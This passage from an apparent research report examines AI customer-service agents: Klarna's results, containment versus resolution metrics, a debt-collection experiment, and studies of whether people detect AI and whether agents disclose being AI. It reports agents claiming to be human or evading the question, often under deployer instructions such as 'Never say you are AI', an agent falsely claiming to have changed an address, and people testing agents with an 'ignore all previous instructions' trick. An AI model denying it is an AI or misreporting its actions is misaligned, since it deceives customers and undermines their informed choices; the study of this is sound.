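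At 160 working hours a month, 700 people would have had about three minutes for each of those conversations. Human agents can handle several chats at once, but the figure still suggests that many of the conversations were short and simple.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had resulted in "lower quality". He said that customers should always be able to reach a person and that Klarna was recruiting. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that this recruitment consisted of two freelancers in a pilot scheme. Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left, and a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first".

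Klarna stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink, but it never ran its support without people, so the popular story that it replaced its support staff with AI and then had to hire them back is wrong on both counts. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes Siemiatkowski on "the few thousand human agents" that Klarna was outsourcing at the time. The AI's share of the work did not fall afterwards either. On a November 2025 earnings call reported by CX Dive, Siemiatkowski said that the AI was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal AI assistant that also shops for the customer.

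It is harder to establish what was wrong with the quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an agent that could not handle complicated questions. Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, had a similar experience when he tried the agent in 2024. Ivanova quotes him as finding that it "recites exact docs" and quickly passes the customer to a human. A security executive in Goldman's article instead blames Klarna's change of course on invented answers, but gives no example, and Orosz praised the agent for not making things up.

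CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* points out that Klarna's satisfaction figures don't fit easily with Siemiatkowski's remark. One explanation is that the AI and the staff were answering different questions. Suppose staff used to satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 70% of those with hard ones. The AI takes over all the easy questions and satisfies 70% of those customers. The staff, who now get only the hard questions, still satisfy 70%. The AI is then "on par" with human agents, even though customers with easy questions are less likely to be satisfied than before.

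Klarna also claimed that customer satisfaction did not drop after the rollout. That would rule out this explanation if the company averaged satisfaction over all its customers, but it hasn't published how it measured it.

The savings are easier to check. CX Dive reported that Klarna's customer-service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 to $0.19 in the two years to early 2025. Customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier, despite a claimed saving of $60 million. But the number of active users had grown by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The AI may well have saved money, though these costs include other operations, and the cost per user might have fallen anyway as the company grew.

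### How containment can rise while resolution falls

Klarna's two-thirds figure is the share of chats that its AI handled, which is close to containment, the share of contacts that never reach a person. The figure would rise if the agent improved, but also if customers found it harder to reach a person, for example because a company removed the "talk to a person" button from its chat window.

| | With the button | Without it |
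|---|---|---|
| Contacts that end with the AI | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| of which solved | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| Contacts handed to staff | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| of which solved | 4,500 | 2,700 |
| Containment | 50% | 70% |
| Resolution | 85% | 73% |

Each month, the AI solves 600 more problems than before, because some customers who used to ask for a person didn't need one. But staff solve 1,800 fewer, so 1,200 more customers leave with their problem unsolved. A manager who sees only the first number would report a 20-point improvement.

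Repeat contacts make the effect worse. If a customer gives up on the AI twice and reaches a person on the third attempt, the log may show three contacts, two of them contained by the AI. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is more useful because people with unsolved problems often write again, though it leaves out those who give up for good.

### Comparing one company's rate with another's

Vendors often quote resolution rates for the companies that use their products. A wide spread between companies using the same product can come from differences in the questions they receive, as well as from how they set up the agent. Suppose an agent solves 90% of order-tracking requests and 40% of billing disputes wherever it is installed. A shop where 80% of contacts are about tracking and the rest are billing disputes would report a resolution rate of 80%. A lender where only 30% of contacts are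 as easy as tracking requests, and the rest are as hard as billing disputes, would report 55%, even though the agent performs the same on each type of question.

How a company defines "resolved" matters as much. It can count a contact as resolved when the customer confirms it, when the customer doesn't write again within a few days, or when a reviewer reads the transcript and agrees. The same chats can produce a different rate under each definition. Counting silence is the most generous because it includes customers who gave up. It would also have included Cursor's user if they had believed Sam and not written again.

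Comparing agent builds requires the same mix of requests and the same definition of success at every company. τ^τ-bench and similar tests are designed to meet both conditions, but a vendor's list of success stories usually meets neither.

### The debt-collection experiment

Debt collection at a large online lender in China allows a much fairer comparison between AI and people. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the company's calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, using more than 22 million cases from April 2021 to late 2022. Collecting a debt differs from answering a support question because the customer doesn't want what the company is asking for. But the outcome is unusually clear, since the borrower either pays or doesn't and nobody has to judge whether the call resolved the issue.

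The lender ran the main experiment itself. Each month it randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts on which borrowers had fallen behind for the second time, then randomly split them into two equal groups. People called borrowers in one group from the second day after the missed payment. An AI called borrowers in the other group until the fifth day, and people took over on the sixth. Any later difference between the groups must come from those first few days.

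A second comparison uses a company rule that left debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding with the AI almost permanently, while people called about all larger debts by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so comparing debts just above and below the cutoff (a regression discontinuity design) shows the effect of leaving debts with the AI.

The table shows how much less the lender collected from the borrowers assigned to AI, in percentage points of the overdue payment. A gap of 12 means 12 yuan less for every 100 yuan overdue. (Choi and colleagues discount later repayments slightly, at 24% a year.)

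| Days overdue | AI first, people from day 6 | AI throughout, small debts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | – |
| 10 | 2 | – |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 360 | about 0.8 | about 5 |

Human callers closed most of the gap within days of taking over from the AI. Surprisingly, the remaining 0.8 percentage points barely shrank over the next eleven months, even though both groups were dealing only with people by then. The average overdue payment across all the cases was 1,128 yuan, so the remaining gap amounts to only about 9 yuan per borrower. But borrowers whom the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments.

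Choi and colleagues suggest that contact from an AI may do lasting damage to the relationship. To check whether any weak first call has this effect, they looked at calls from inexperienced staff and calls at weekends. Those also lowered repayment at first, but most of the difference disappeared within a few days. This supports their interpretation, although a larger initial shortfall might also take longer to make up.

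### Why the AI collected less

The AI made fewer calls than human callers, with a gap of nearly one a day in the randomised group. To keep this from affecting the comparison, the researchers looked only at the first call each borrower answered on the first day of contact. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but the conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. The share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower.

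The gap in promises may be slightly inflated, because human callers recorded whether a borrower had promised to pay, and a promise let them keep the case for another day. But the lender deducted 300 yuan from a caller's pay for each false label, about 6% of an average month's salary. Payments are harder to exaggerate, and the gap in payments was nearly as wide. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to the AI than one made to a human. Choi and colleagues think people may feel less obliged to a machine.

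Among the small debts, the AI did almost as well as people did when borrowers had good credit scores, with a long-run gap of only about two points. It did worse when borrowers had poor scores. A reminder is probably enough for someone who forgot to pay, while someone short of money needs persuading or a payment plan. The pattern was similar at Klarna, where the AI seems to have handled the simple questions well.

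The lender also upgraded the AI five times, mostly to improve its speech recognition and understanding, and randomly assigned cases to the old and new versions. The improvements between August and October 2021 added three points to the amount collected by the fifth day. The business model, borrowers and task stayed the same, so this is evidence that how an AI agent is built affects its performance.

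Most of that gain disappeared on day six. The better AI had already collected from the easier borrowers, so the staff who took over collected three points less than before. A company that compared its staff's results before and after the upgrade would have wrongly concluded that its staff had got worse. A support team can likewise appear to get worse after an AI takes over easy requests such as password resets.

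Even after accounting for salaries, the AI was less cost-effective than people, except on small debts, where it matched them. That calculation excludes the costs of recruiting and managing staff and of developing the AI.

### Whether newer agents would do better

The lender's AI followed a four-stage script, unlike the language-model agents in the previous sections. It sorted each answer into one of seven categories and spoke in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise. If it couldn't classify an answer, for example because the borrower was shouting, it ended the call. Although the experiment is good evidence about this system, it is weak evidence about one from 2026, which could discuss a borrower's problems at length.

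The task also matters. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which an AI that did not say it was an AI sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. The renewal was an attractive offer, so customers had something to gain from the call.

A more flexible agent can make different mistakes. In the simulated negotiations of *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), the models conceded more than human negotiators. The scripted AI could not do that, because it never offered an extension beyond the end of the day. The agents that broke their rule by refunding polite customers had a similar weakness.

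Some developers restrict what their agents are free to do. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai voice agent for debt collection that can speak only sentences from an approved list. The law requires a collector to confirm that it has reached the debtor before it mentions the debt, and each lender turns such rules into its own procedure. One specification generates the agent's instructions, controls which tools it may use and defines the tests. The researchers trained a small model on 2,506 conversations from 297 randomised procedures, then tested it on four procedures that were not in its training data. The tests did not use live calls, so they don't show whether borrowers would pay.

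### Human agents vary too

Customers who get a bad answer from a company by phone may do better by calling again, and this was true long before AI. At the Chinese lender, the result depended on whether the first caller was experienced and whether the call was made on a weekend. The lender's fines for false labels show that it expected some staff to record promises nobody had made, much as the voice agent in τ-Voice falsely claimed to have changed an address.

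People were also involved in Moffatt's case. Moffatt phoned Air Canada about the discount on the day of the chat, and an employee quoted a fare of roughly $380 each way. The tribunal saw no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying after the trip. Doing so might have prevented the dispute. The ruling itself contains two addition errors. By its own figures, the two tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the first flight at the reduced fare would have cost $464.23, not $474.23. Together, the errors reduced Moffatt's damages by $20.

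An AI agent's failure rate means little without the failure rate of people handling the same requests. The comparison also depends on those people's experience, since an agent may do better than a new recruit but worse than someone with ten years' experience. A company that loses its experienced staff can't later choose to have them handle requests instead. Leggett criticized Klarna for this, saying it had laid off people who knew the company well.

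Human and AI errors also spread differently. An employee who has misunderstood the refund rule misleads the customers that employee serves, and a colleague may notice. A wrong page in an AI agent's knowledge base can affect every customer who asks about the subject until somebody corrects it. Two support operations could therefore have the same average error rate while one makes scattered mistakes and the other makes the same mistake thousands of times. The repeated mistake is more dangerous on the day it happens, but one correction can end it.

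### What incidents leave out

Public cases are very weak evidence of how often agents fail, because the press rarely covers routine successes such as a correctly traced parcel. Databases of AI incidents have the same bias. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cursor, *Incident 1039*, summarises reports from users and the press. The page also describes a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that collects incidents automatically from news sources.

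Incident lists don't show how often AI customer-service agents fail. If one in a thousand of Klarna's 2.3 million first-month conversations had gone badly wrong, 2,300 customers would have had reason to complain. An incident list might contain one of those cases or none, even if the true rate were ten times higher.

Some failures are also more likely than others to become public. Cursor's customers were programmers who compared their experiences on forums, and Moffatt kept a screenshot and was willing to spend months pursuing a few hundred dollars. In both cases, the customers had discovered that the answer was wrong. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may never find out, because the refusal sounds like company policy.

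## How often people do not realise they are talking to an AI

Customers who mistake an AI for a person are hard to count, because those who have not discovered the mistake cannot report it in a survey. Company logs can show whether the agent said it was an AI, but not whether the customer noticed.

The answer depends on how many agents disclose that they are AI, how many customers miss the disclosure, and how many detect the AI without it. Let u be the share of AI conversations with no disclosure and m the share of disclosures that customers miss. Let d be the chance that a customer who got no disclosure, or missed it, works out the truth anyway. Then

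unaware share = (u + (1 − u) × m) × (1 − d)

Suppose u is 20%, m is 30% and d is 50%. Out of 1,000 conversations, there would be 200 in which the agent never discloses that it is an AI, and another 240 in which it does but the customer misses it. Half of these 440 customers work it out anyway, so the other 220, or 22% of all customers, do not realise they are talking to an AI. These inputs are invented, and other plausible values give very different answers.

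| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure (u) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Disclosures missed (m) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Detect the AI anyway (d) | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Unaware share | 4% | 22% | 57% |

In the middle case, more customers are unaware that they are talking to an AI because they missed a disclosure than because the company didn't make one. The share who are unaware would fall from 22% to 15% if every company disclosed, and to 10% if nobody missed the existing disclosures. The formula may underestimate this share, since somebody who skims past a notice is probably less likely than average to notice an odd turn of phrase.

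### What customers can report

In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026) by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 62.6% of a representative sample of 503 people in the UK said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Of the experiences they described, 90% involved customer service, most often with shops and banks.

That figure doesn't show how many people were wrong. Customers who suspected they were talking to a bot would answer yes whether or not they were right, and customers who chatted with an AI without suspecting it would answer no.

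Invoca, which sells AI agents, surveyed 700 Americans who had recently made a major purchase, such as insurance or a car (Andersen, 2026, *AI in Customer Experience*). Asked whether they had ever realised afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, 37% said yes, 14% weren't sure and 49% said they had "never been fooled".

Invoca's headline figure is that 63% had either never realised they were talking to an AI or weren't sure. Invoca got this by adding the 14% to the 49%, which counts everyone who reported never being fooled as having failed to notice. Some of them may have spotted every AI they met, and others may never have met one. Invoca also has a commercial reason to prefer the larger number, because Andersen presents it as a sign of how polished AI agents have become.

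The 37% is more useful, as a minimum for the share of these buyers who have been mistaken at least once, though we can infer little from it about how often they are mistaken. A small error rate per conversation can produce a large share of people who remember being fooled. If a customer has a 5% chance of being fooled in each conversation, the chance of it happening at least once in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

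### Disclosures that customers miss

Twilio, which sells communications software to companies, asked brands and consumers whether AI agents disclose that they are AI. According to its *Your customers don't hate AI — they hate you lying about it*, 81% of brands say their agents do so immediately, but only 22% of consumers say this happens.

One figure counts brands, so a small firm and a large bank each count as one, and the other probably reflects consumers' general impressions of the companies they deal with. A consumer who took an AI for a person wouldn't have counted that conversation. If both figures were shares of conversations, u would be 19%, and customers would miss 73% of the disclosures that agents made. Since they aren't, the gap between them suggests that many disclosures fail, but we can't use it to calculate m.

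Twilio suggests some plausible reasons why customers don't realise they are talking to an AI. The disclosure may be in a small welcome message that the customer scrolls past, or may appear in the website chat but not in text messages. A voice agent may say it once, quickly, before the caller is paying attention. Some companies call the AI only an "agent", a word customers also use for human staff. Cursor's support bot signed its emails with a human name, "Sam". Twilio sells a tool that checks transcripts for disclosures, so it benefits if companies worry about this, but the explanations don't depend on its figures.

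Twilio says 90% of consumers failed its test of whether they could recognise an AI. The test very probably used voice clips, since Customer Experience Dive reports that it did and gives a breakdown by generation for voice. Twilio's article makes it look like a test of text because it puts the result next to the 75% who believe they can identify a text-based agent.

It is also unclear what counted as failing, and neither account gives the number of clips. If passing required getting three clips out of three right, someone guessing at random would fail seven times in eight, so a 90% failure rate would be close to chance. If each person judged a single AI clip, a 90% failure rate would mean that nearly everyone took the AI for a human.

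None of these surveys counted disclosures directly. To do that, an independent auditor would have to contact a sample of companies and record what each agent announces. Without such an audit, the estimate of u relies largely on what companies report about themselves.

### Why the detection experiments disagree

Researchers running experiments know which voices are synthetic, so they can measure how often people detect them without relying on customers to find out. Their results range from almost everyone noticing to people being almost unable to tell the difference.

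Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking with nine speech-to-speech systems, then asked 397 people, in an online game, to judge whether one of the speakers was human or a machine. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 Americans the openings of invented scam calls. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 people on video calls with AI characters instructed to pass as human. In a text experiment described in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, people chatted with a human and an AI side by side and had to pick the human.

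| Experiment | What people judged | Warned about AI? | Could ask questions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Recorded dialogues, 20–60 seconds | Yes | No | Took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Recorded voices, 10–15 seconds | Yes | No | 132 of 352 judgements correct (37.5%) |
| Barrington and colleagues | Live video calls, mostly over ten minutes | No | Yes | 80.5% said they knew within ten seconds |
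| UC San Diego | Live text chats, five minutes | Yes | Yes | Picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time |

Only 1% of the people on the video calls said they never realised they were talking to an AI, even though they had not been warned. Seeing the AI helped them a lot. They mentioned unnatural movement most often, along with facial expressions and lips that didn't match the words. The AI also took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between people. Phone callers have no picture, and some of the voice agents in the earlier tests begin to speak in about a second.

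The way the researchers asked may also have raised the figure. After the call, they asked participants how long it had taken them to realise that they were talking to an AI. The question itself revealed this, and participants who had only just found out might have preferred to remember suspecting it early on.

Participants who heard the scam recordings probably did no better or worse than guessing, even though they scored below 50%. Much of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because Bhatti and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. People who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest would be expected to score 37.5%. A second analysis is more informative because it separates the ability to tell voices apart from a habit of favouring one answer. It put that ability at about zero.

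The design made the task unusually hard. The human speakers read the same scripts as the synthetic voices, including the written "um"s and pauses, which may have made the humans sound less natural than usual. Listeners also heard only 10 to 15 seconds of one voice and never heard it respond to anything.

The dialogues in *Human or Machine?* gave listeners more clues. The systems kept track of the conversation almost as well as people did, but they had a regular rhythm, weak emotion, formal phrasing and a tendency to agree with everything, which made them recognisable as machines. Listeners correctly identified 84% of the dialogues with these systems, but only 64% of those in which speech synthesisers read out a written script for both speakers. The scam recordings were more like the scripted dialogues, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

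A support call could be harder to judge than either. Human support staff also follow scripts, apologise often and speak more formally than friends do, so some of the cues that gave the systems away would be less useful. Li and colleagues used studio recordings, whereas a phone line removes much of the detail in a voice. On the other hand, real callers can notice the pauses between speakers, which Li and colleagues evened out. Callers can also interrupt, change their request or ask a question that the agent handles strangely.

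### Text chats are harder to judge

In a text chat, customers can't hear a voice. In the San Diego experiment, people chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the actual human. The model had been given a persona, instructions on what kind of person to imitate, and it did much worse without one. Most support agents have no such persona, though a human name and a chatty tone bring them closer to having one.

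People did better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), an experiment in which humans and AI agents joined short group text discussions. They could generally tell which participants were AI, though some agents still passed as human. Unlike people in a group discussion, a support customer has no other writers to compare with the agent, and is usually focused on a problem such as a missing parcel rather than on who is typing.

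### Experience and newer voices

People might get better at recognising AI as they use it more. In *Human or Machine?*, the listeners who knew AI best were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. But *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the San Diego transcripts, reports that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use was consistently related to accuracy. In the scam study, the 41% of participants who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes misjudged an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips, hardly better than the overall average of 10.

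The evidence on age also conflicts. Younger listeners did better in *Human or Machine?*, but Twilio found that Generation X and baby boomers were about twice as good as younger people at recognising AI voices, according to Customer Experience Dive. Generation X did best, but succeeded only 14% of the time. Familiarity may help more with the sound of a voice than with text, but no age group seems able to recognise AI reliably.

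The systems have changed since Li and colleagues ran their experiment, which tested models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and collected judgements until September 2025. Liberman (2026), in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, names GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live among the leading voice systems of June 2026, and newer ones have followed. The experiment included none of these, so detection is probably harder now than its figures suggest. Measuring how much harder would require running the game again with current voices.

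A reasonable but weak guess is that about half of customers would realise an undisclosed phone agent is an AI. The true rate probably varies a great deal with the voice, the length of the call and whether anything goes wrong.

### Calls that passed as human

Companies were building phone agents that sounded human well before today's models. In May 2018, Google presented recordings of Duplex, an experimental system, phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the staff who answered gave no sign of knowing it was a machine. After criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. In 2024, Wired reported that a phone agent sold by the start-up Bland AI for sales and support calls told people in tests that it was human.

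In May 2026, an ABC Radio host in Brisbane, Australia, got a call from "Daniel" about selling property shortly before she went on air. According to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), she took several minutes to realise that Daniel was an AI. By her account, it did not say at the start that it was an AI or that it was recording the call.

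Several minutes is much longer than the ten seconds most people reported on the video calls. One call can't establish a typical time, and this one became public only because the host eventually noticed. Many routine support calls would have ended by then. A customer who phones to ask when a parcel will arrive may hang up satisfied after a minute, still believing they spoke to a person.

Jean Burgess, a professor at Queensland University of Technology, told the ADM+S Centre that such an agent probably runs on an ordinary language model with instructions to stay in its role and steer the conversation back to the sale. She compared it to call-centre workers who must follow a script. Instructions like these may also stop the agent from answering directly when somebody asks what it is.

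### Whether an agent admits to being an AI when asked

A customer who suspects they are talking to an AI can ask, but whether they get a truthful answer depends on the model, the wording of the question and, most of all, the deployer's instructions.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models whether they were human or AI, using 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?" They also tested two of the models in speech. When told to be a helpful assistant, most of the models almost always disclosed that they were AI. When told to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most of the text models disclosed this less than 50% of the time, even though nothing told them to hide it. When told not to admit to being an AI, every text model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time.

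The British researchers then built *RealityTest* to make the questions and situations more realistic. They gave 784 people in 49 countries imaginary conversations, for example with a bank about a suspicious payment, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of responses. In others, they asked about the speaker's life, requested a video call or tried a trick such as telling the speaker to ignore all previous instructions and supply a pancake recipe. Despite the instructions, people didn't test the speaker's identity in 37% of responses.

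The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role. In the bank scenario, the instructions described a professional, helpful and concise customer service representative and didn't mention disclosing that it was an AI. Averaged over the models, customer-service agents disclosed that they were AI in 40% of text cases and 35% of speech cases.

A company can therefore end up with an agent that claims to be human, or evades the question, without intending to deceive anyone, if it writes the agent's job description and forgets about disclosure. Of all the graded answers, including those from agents playing scammers and companions, 45% disclosed that the agent was an AI, 35% claimed to be human and 20% were evasive.

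If 31% of suspicious customers ask directly and 40% of those get an honest answer, about one in eight suspicious customers learn the truth by asking directly. Customers may ask directly more often in real support chats than participants did across all these scenarios, and indirect questions sometimes get honest answers too. But participants had been told to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and ordinary customers with a billing problem may not bother.

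The models differed widely over all the roles and languages:

| Text model | Disclosed when asked directly |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 8% |

GPT-5.1 disclosed that it was an AI far more often than OpenAI's older GPT-4o, so models from the same laboratory can behave very differently. These models are no longer the newest, and their successors may do better or worse. Changing the model behind a customer-service agent could change how honestly the agent answers, even if its instructions stay the same.

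The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. Chance also played a part. The researchers asked each question five times in the same situation, and all five answers fell into the same category in 82% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 52% for Kimi K2. Two customers who ask the same agent the same question can therefore get opposite answers about whether it is an AI.

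The deployer's instructions can prevent nearly all of this disclosure. The three models that most often disclosed they were AI in text, and the three that did so most often in speech, were tested further. They disclosed in 75% to 91% of cases when given no role, and in 52% to 78% when given one. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" reduced the rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% to below 5%.

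Instructions can also make models more likely to disclose that they are AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 models in roles such as financial adviser and neurosurgeon by asking about their knowledge and expertise. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. The questions were less direct than "Are you an AI?", so these rates aren't comparable with those in *RealityTest*.

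An instruction to disclose won't protect customers from a company that wants to deceive them. When Gausen and colleagues put an instruction to always disclose before an instruction to deny being an AI, the disclosure rate stayed below 25%. They argue that laboratories should train models to admit to being AI whenever somebody asks directly, whatever the deployer has written. One objection is that this would spoil legitimate role-play, such as an AI companion playing a fictional character. They answer that the fiction can continue until the user chooses to ask. This is hardly a problem in customer service, since a customer who asks whether the agent is human presumably wants to know.

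They acknowledge that their proposal does nothing for customers who never ask. In the formula, it would raise d among suspicious customers but leave u and m unchanged.

### Taking a person for an AI

People also mistake humans for AI. In *Human or Machine?*, listeners took real people for machines 13% of the time in English and 30% in Chinese. Among participants who heard the scam recordings, "AI" was the most common label for five of the eight human clips. The online discussions collected for *RealityTest* include one about call-centre workers who are tired of customers mistaking them for bots.

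These errors matter more when most calls still go to people. Suppose 20 of 100 calls reach an AI and callers, like the listeners, detect 84% of them, or about 17. If callers also suspected 13% of the 80 human agents, they would wrongly suspect about 10 people, so more than a third of their suspicions would be mistaken. At the Chinese rate of 30%, they would wrongly suspect 24 people, and most of their suspicions would be mistaken.

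A company can cause this confusion itself. In September 2026, Meta expanded a test of a feature that lets its AI agent, Muse, phone businesses for users, for example to book a haircut. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Meta was also testing a version in which Muse could pass the request to a call-centre worker, who made the call. How often this happened was unclear.

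Here the user could be mistaken about whether a human or an AI was handling the request. According to an employee's post, one tester learned only afterwards that a human had made the call, and worried about information they had shared assuming only an AI would see it. Somebody might ask an AI to book a sensitive medical appointment because they would rather not explain it to a stranger.

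## What happens when the agent says it is an AI

Suppose two shops use the same AI agent, which solves 80% of the problems customers bring it. At the first shop, the agent opens by saying it is an AI, and one caller in ten hangs up. At the second, the agent doesn't say so, and everyone stays. Out of 1,000 callers, the agent helps 720 at the first shop and 800 at the second. The first shop may also have to pay staff to deal with the 100 who left. Shops therefore have an incentive not to disclose that the agent is an AI, as long as few customers find out.

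In the Invoca survey, 83% of customers called disclosure important, according to CX Foundation (2026), but that does not necessarily mean they respond well to it. Researchers can measure the reaction by giving everyone the same agent and having it announce that it is an AI to a randomly chosen group.

### The 2019 sales calls

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known result, from the loan-renewal experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly scripted sales call from a person or a chatbot. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it said it was a chatbot before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which would put it slightly below the inexperienced staff.

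Hang-ups did not explain the fall. Customers were curt with the chatbot when it said it was an AI, and they judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though its competence had not changed.

INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* describes how the chatbot told some customers at the start that it was an AI, some later and some not at all. Later disclosure reduced the loss, and so did a customer's previous experience with AI. But late disclosure does little for customers, who have by then listened to the whole pitch without knowing it came from an AI.

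Far more people have used capable AI since then, so the effect is probably smaller today. A sales call also interrupts people with an offer they did not ask for, and they need little reason to refuse it.

### Eleven thousand truck drivers

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) tested disclosure together with a possible remedy. They worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Its chatbot phones drivers to ask whether they still drive a certain route and could take a load. A person later discusses the price with drivers who are interested.

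The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of this call. In the control version, the chatbot called itself "the dispatcher" and did not mention being a machine. The second version added the announcement "I am an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics." Three others made the chatbot sound more human by adding interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", filler words such as "that, uh", or both. The last version combined both kinds of humanlike speech with the announcement.

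They measured whether the driver responded, how long the conversation was, and whether the driver showed an intention to accept the load. The table gives the percentage-point differences from the control version, which come from Xu and colleagues' *Online Appendix*. In the control group, about 85% of drivers responded and 35% showed an intention to accept the load.

| Added to the call | Responded | Conversation length | Willing to take the load |
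|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | −11.1 | No clear change | No clear change (+0.8) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | No clear change | +10.1 |
| Filler words | +7.3 | Longer | +19.7 |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | Longer | +13.3 |
| Interjections, filler words and announcement | No clear change (+1.8) | Slightly longer | +15.0 |

The announcement alone drove away about 11 in every 100 drivers, but the share willing to take the load, out of everyone the chatbot called (including those who did not respond), stayed the same. The drivers who left were apparently mostly ones who would have refused anyway. Given the margin of error, the share willing to take the load could have fallen by about two percentage points, which is still far smaller than the drop in the 2019 sales calls.

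When the chatbot used both interjections and filler words, announcing that it was an AI lowered the response rate by 5.5 percentage points instead of 11.1. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, from Xu's university, UNC Kenan-Flagler, describes the benefit of sounding human as similar with or without disclosure, but that is true only of drivers' willingness to take the load, not of the response rate. Drivers were most willing when the chatbot used filler words alone and made no announcement. The experiment didn't test filler words alone with an announcement, so it can't show whether a chatbot that says it is an AI could match that result.

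Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to customer service. The calls date from 2022 or earlier, the drivers were looking for work, and the experiment measured whether they intended to accept a load, not whether they delivered it. The chatbot that identified itself as one also called itself "the dispatcher" in its next turn, so some drivers may not have registered that it was a machine.

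Drivers were also more likely to give the chatbot information when it used filler words. The share who revealed something rose by 10.6 percentage points with filler words alone, and by 7.5 points when the chatbot used both kinds of humanlike speech and said it was an AI. In one sample call, the driver told the chatbot where the truck was, where its load was going and when it would arrive. Greater trust is a plausible explanation, according to the journal abstract. The extra information helps a dispatcher, but filler words are no evidence that an agent is accurate or discreet. Telling people they are talking to an AI may not be enough to make them more careful if its voice is also designed to put them at ease.

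YunYou later adopted the humanlike speech. Among 572 drivers whom the chatbot called both before and after the change, the response rate rose by about seven points and willingness by 12. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the platform may have contributed.

Sounding human does not always help. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) asked people to imagine contacting an AI representative for help, for example with an online order. Small talk about the flu season at the start of the conversation backfired, which the paper attributes to broken expectations and awkwardness. Perhaps customers tolerate a filler word but not a chat about the flu because only the chat delays the answer.

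### Explaining why an AI is calling

A company could also tell people what they gain from talking to an AI. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial of this at the University of Cologne. A language-model agent phones customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half hear its standard introduction, and the other half also hear a sentence explaining why the company gave an AI the job, for example, to offer earlier appointments. The main outcome is whether the customer books. The researchers also planned to record transfers to staff, call length and calls that end within a minute without a booking.

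The researchers planned to include 8,000 customers in the study between 23 November and 18 December 2025. Its registry entry, last updated on 26 November 2025, contains no results.

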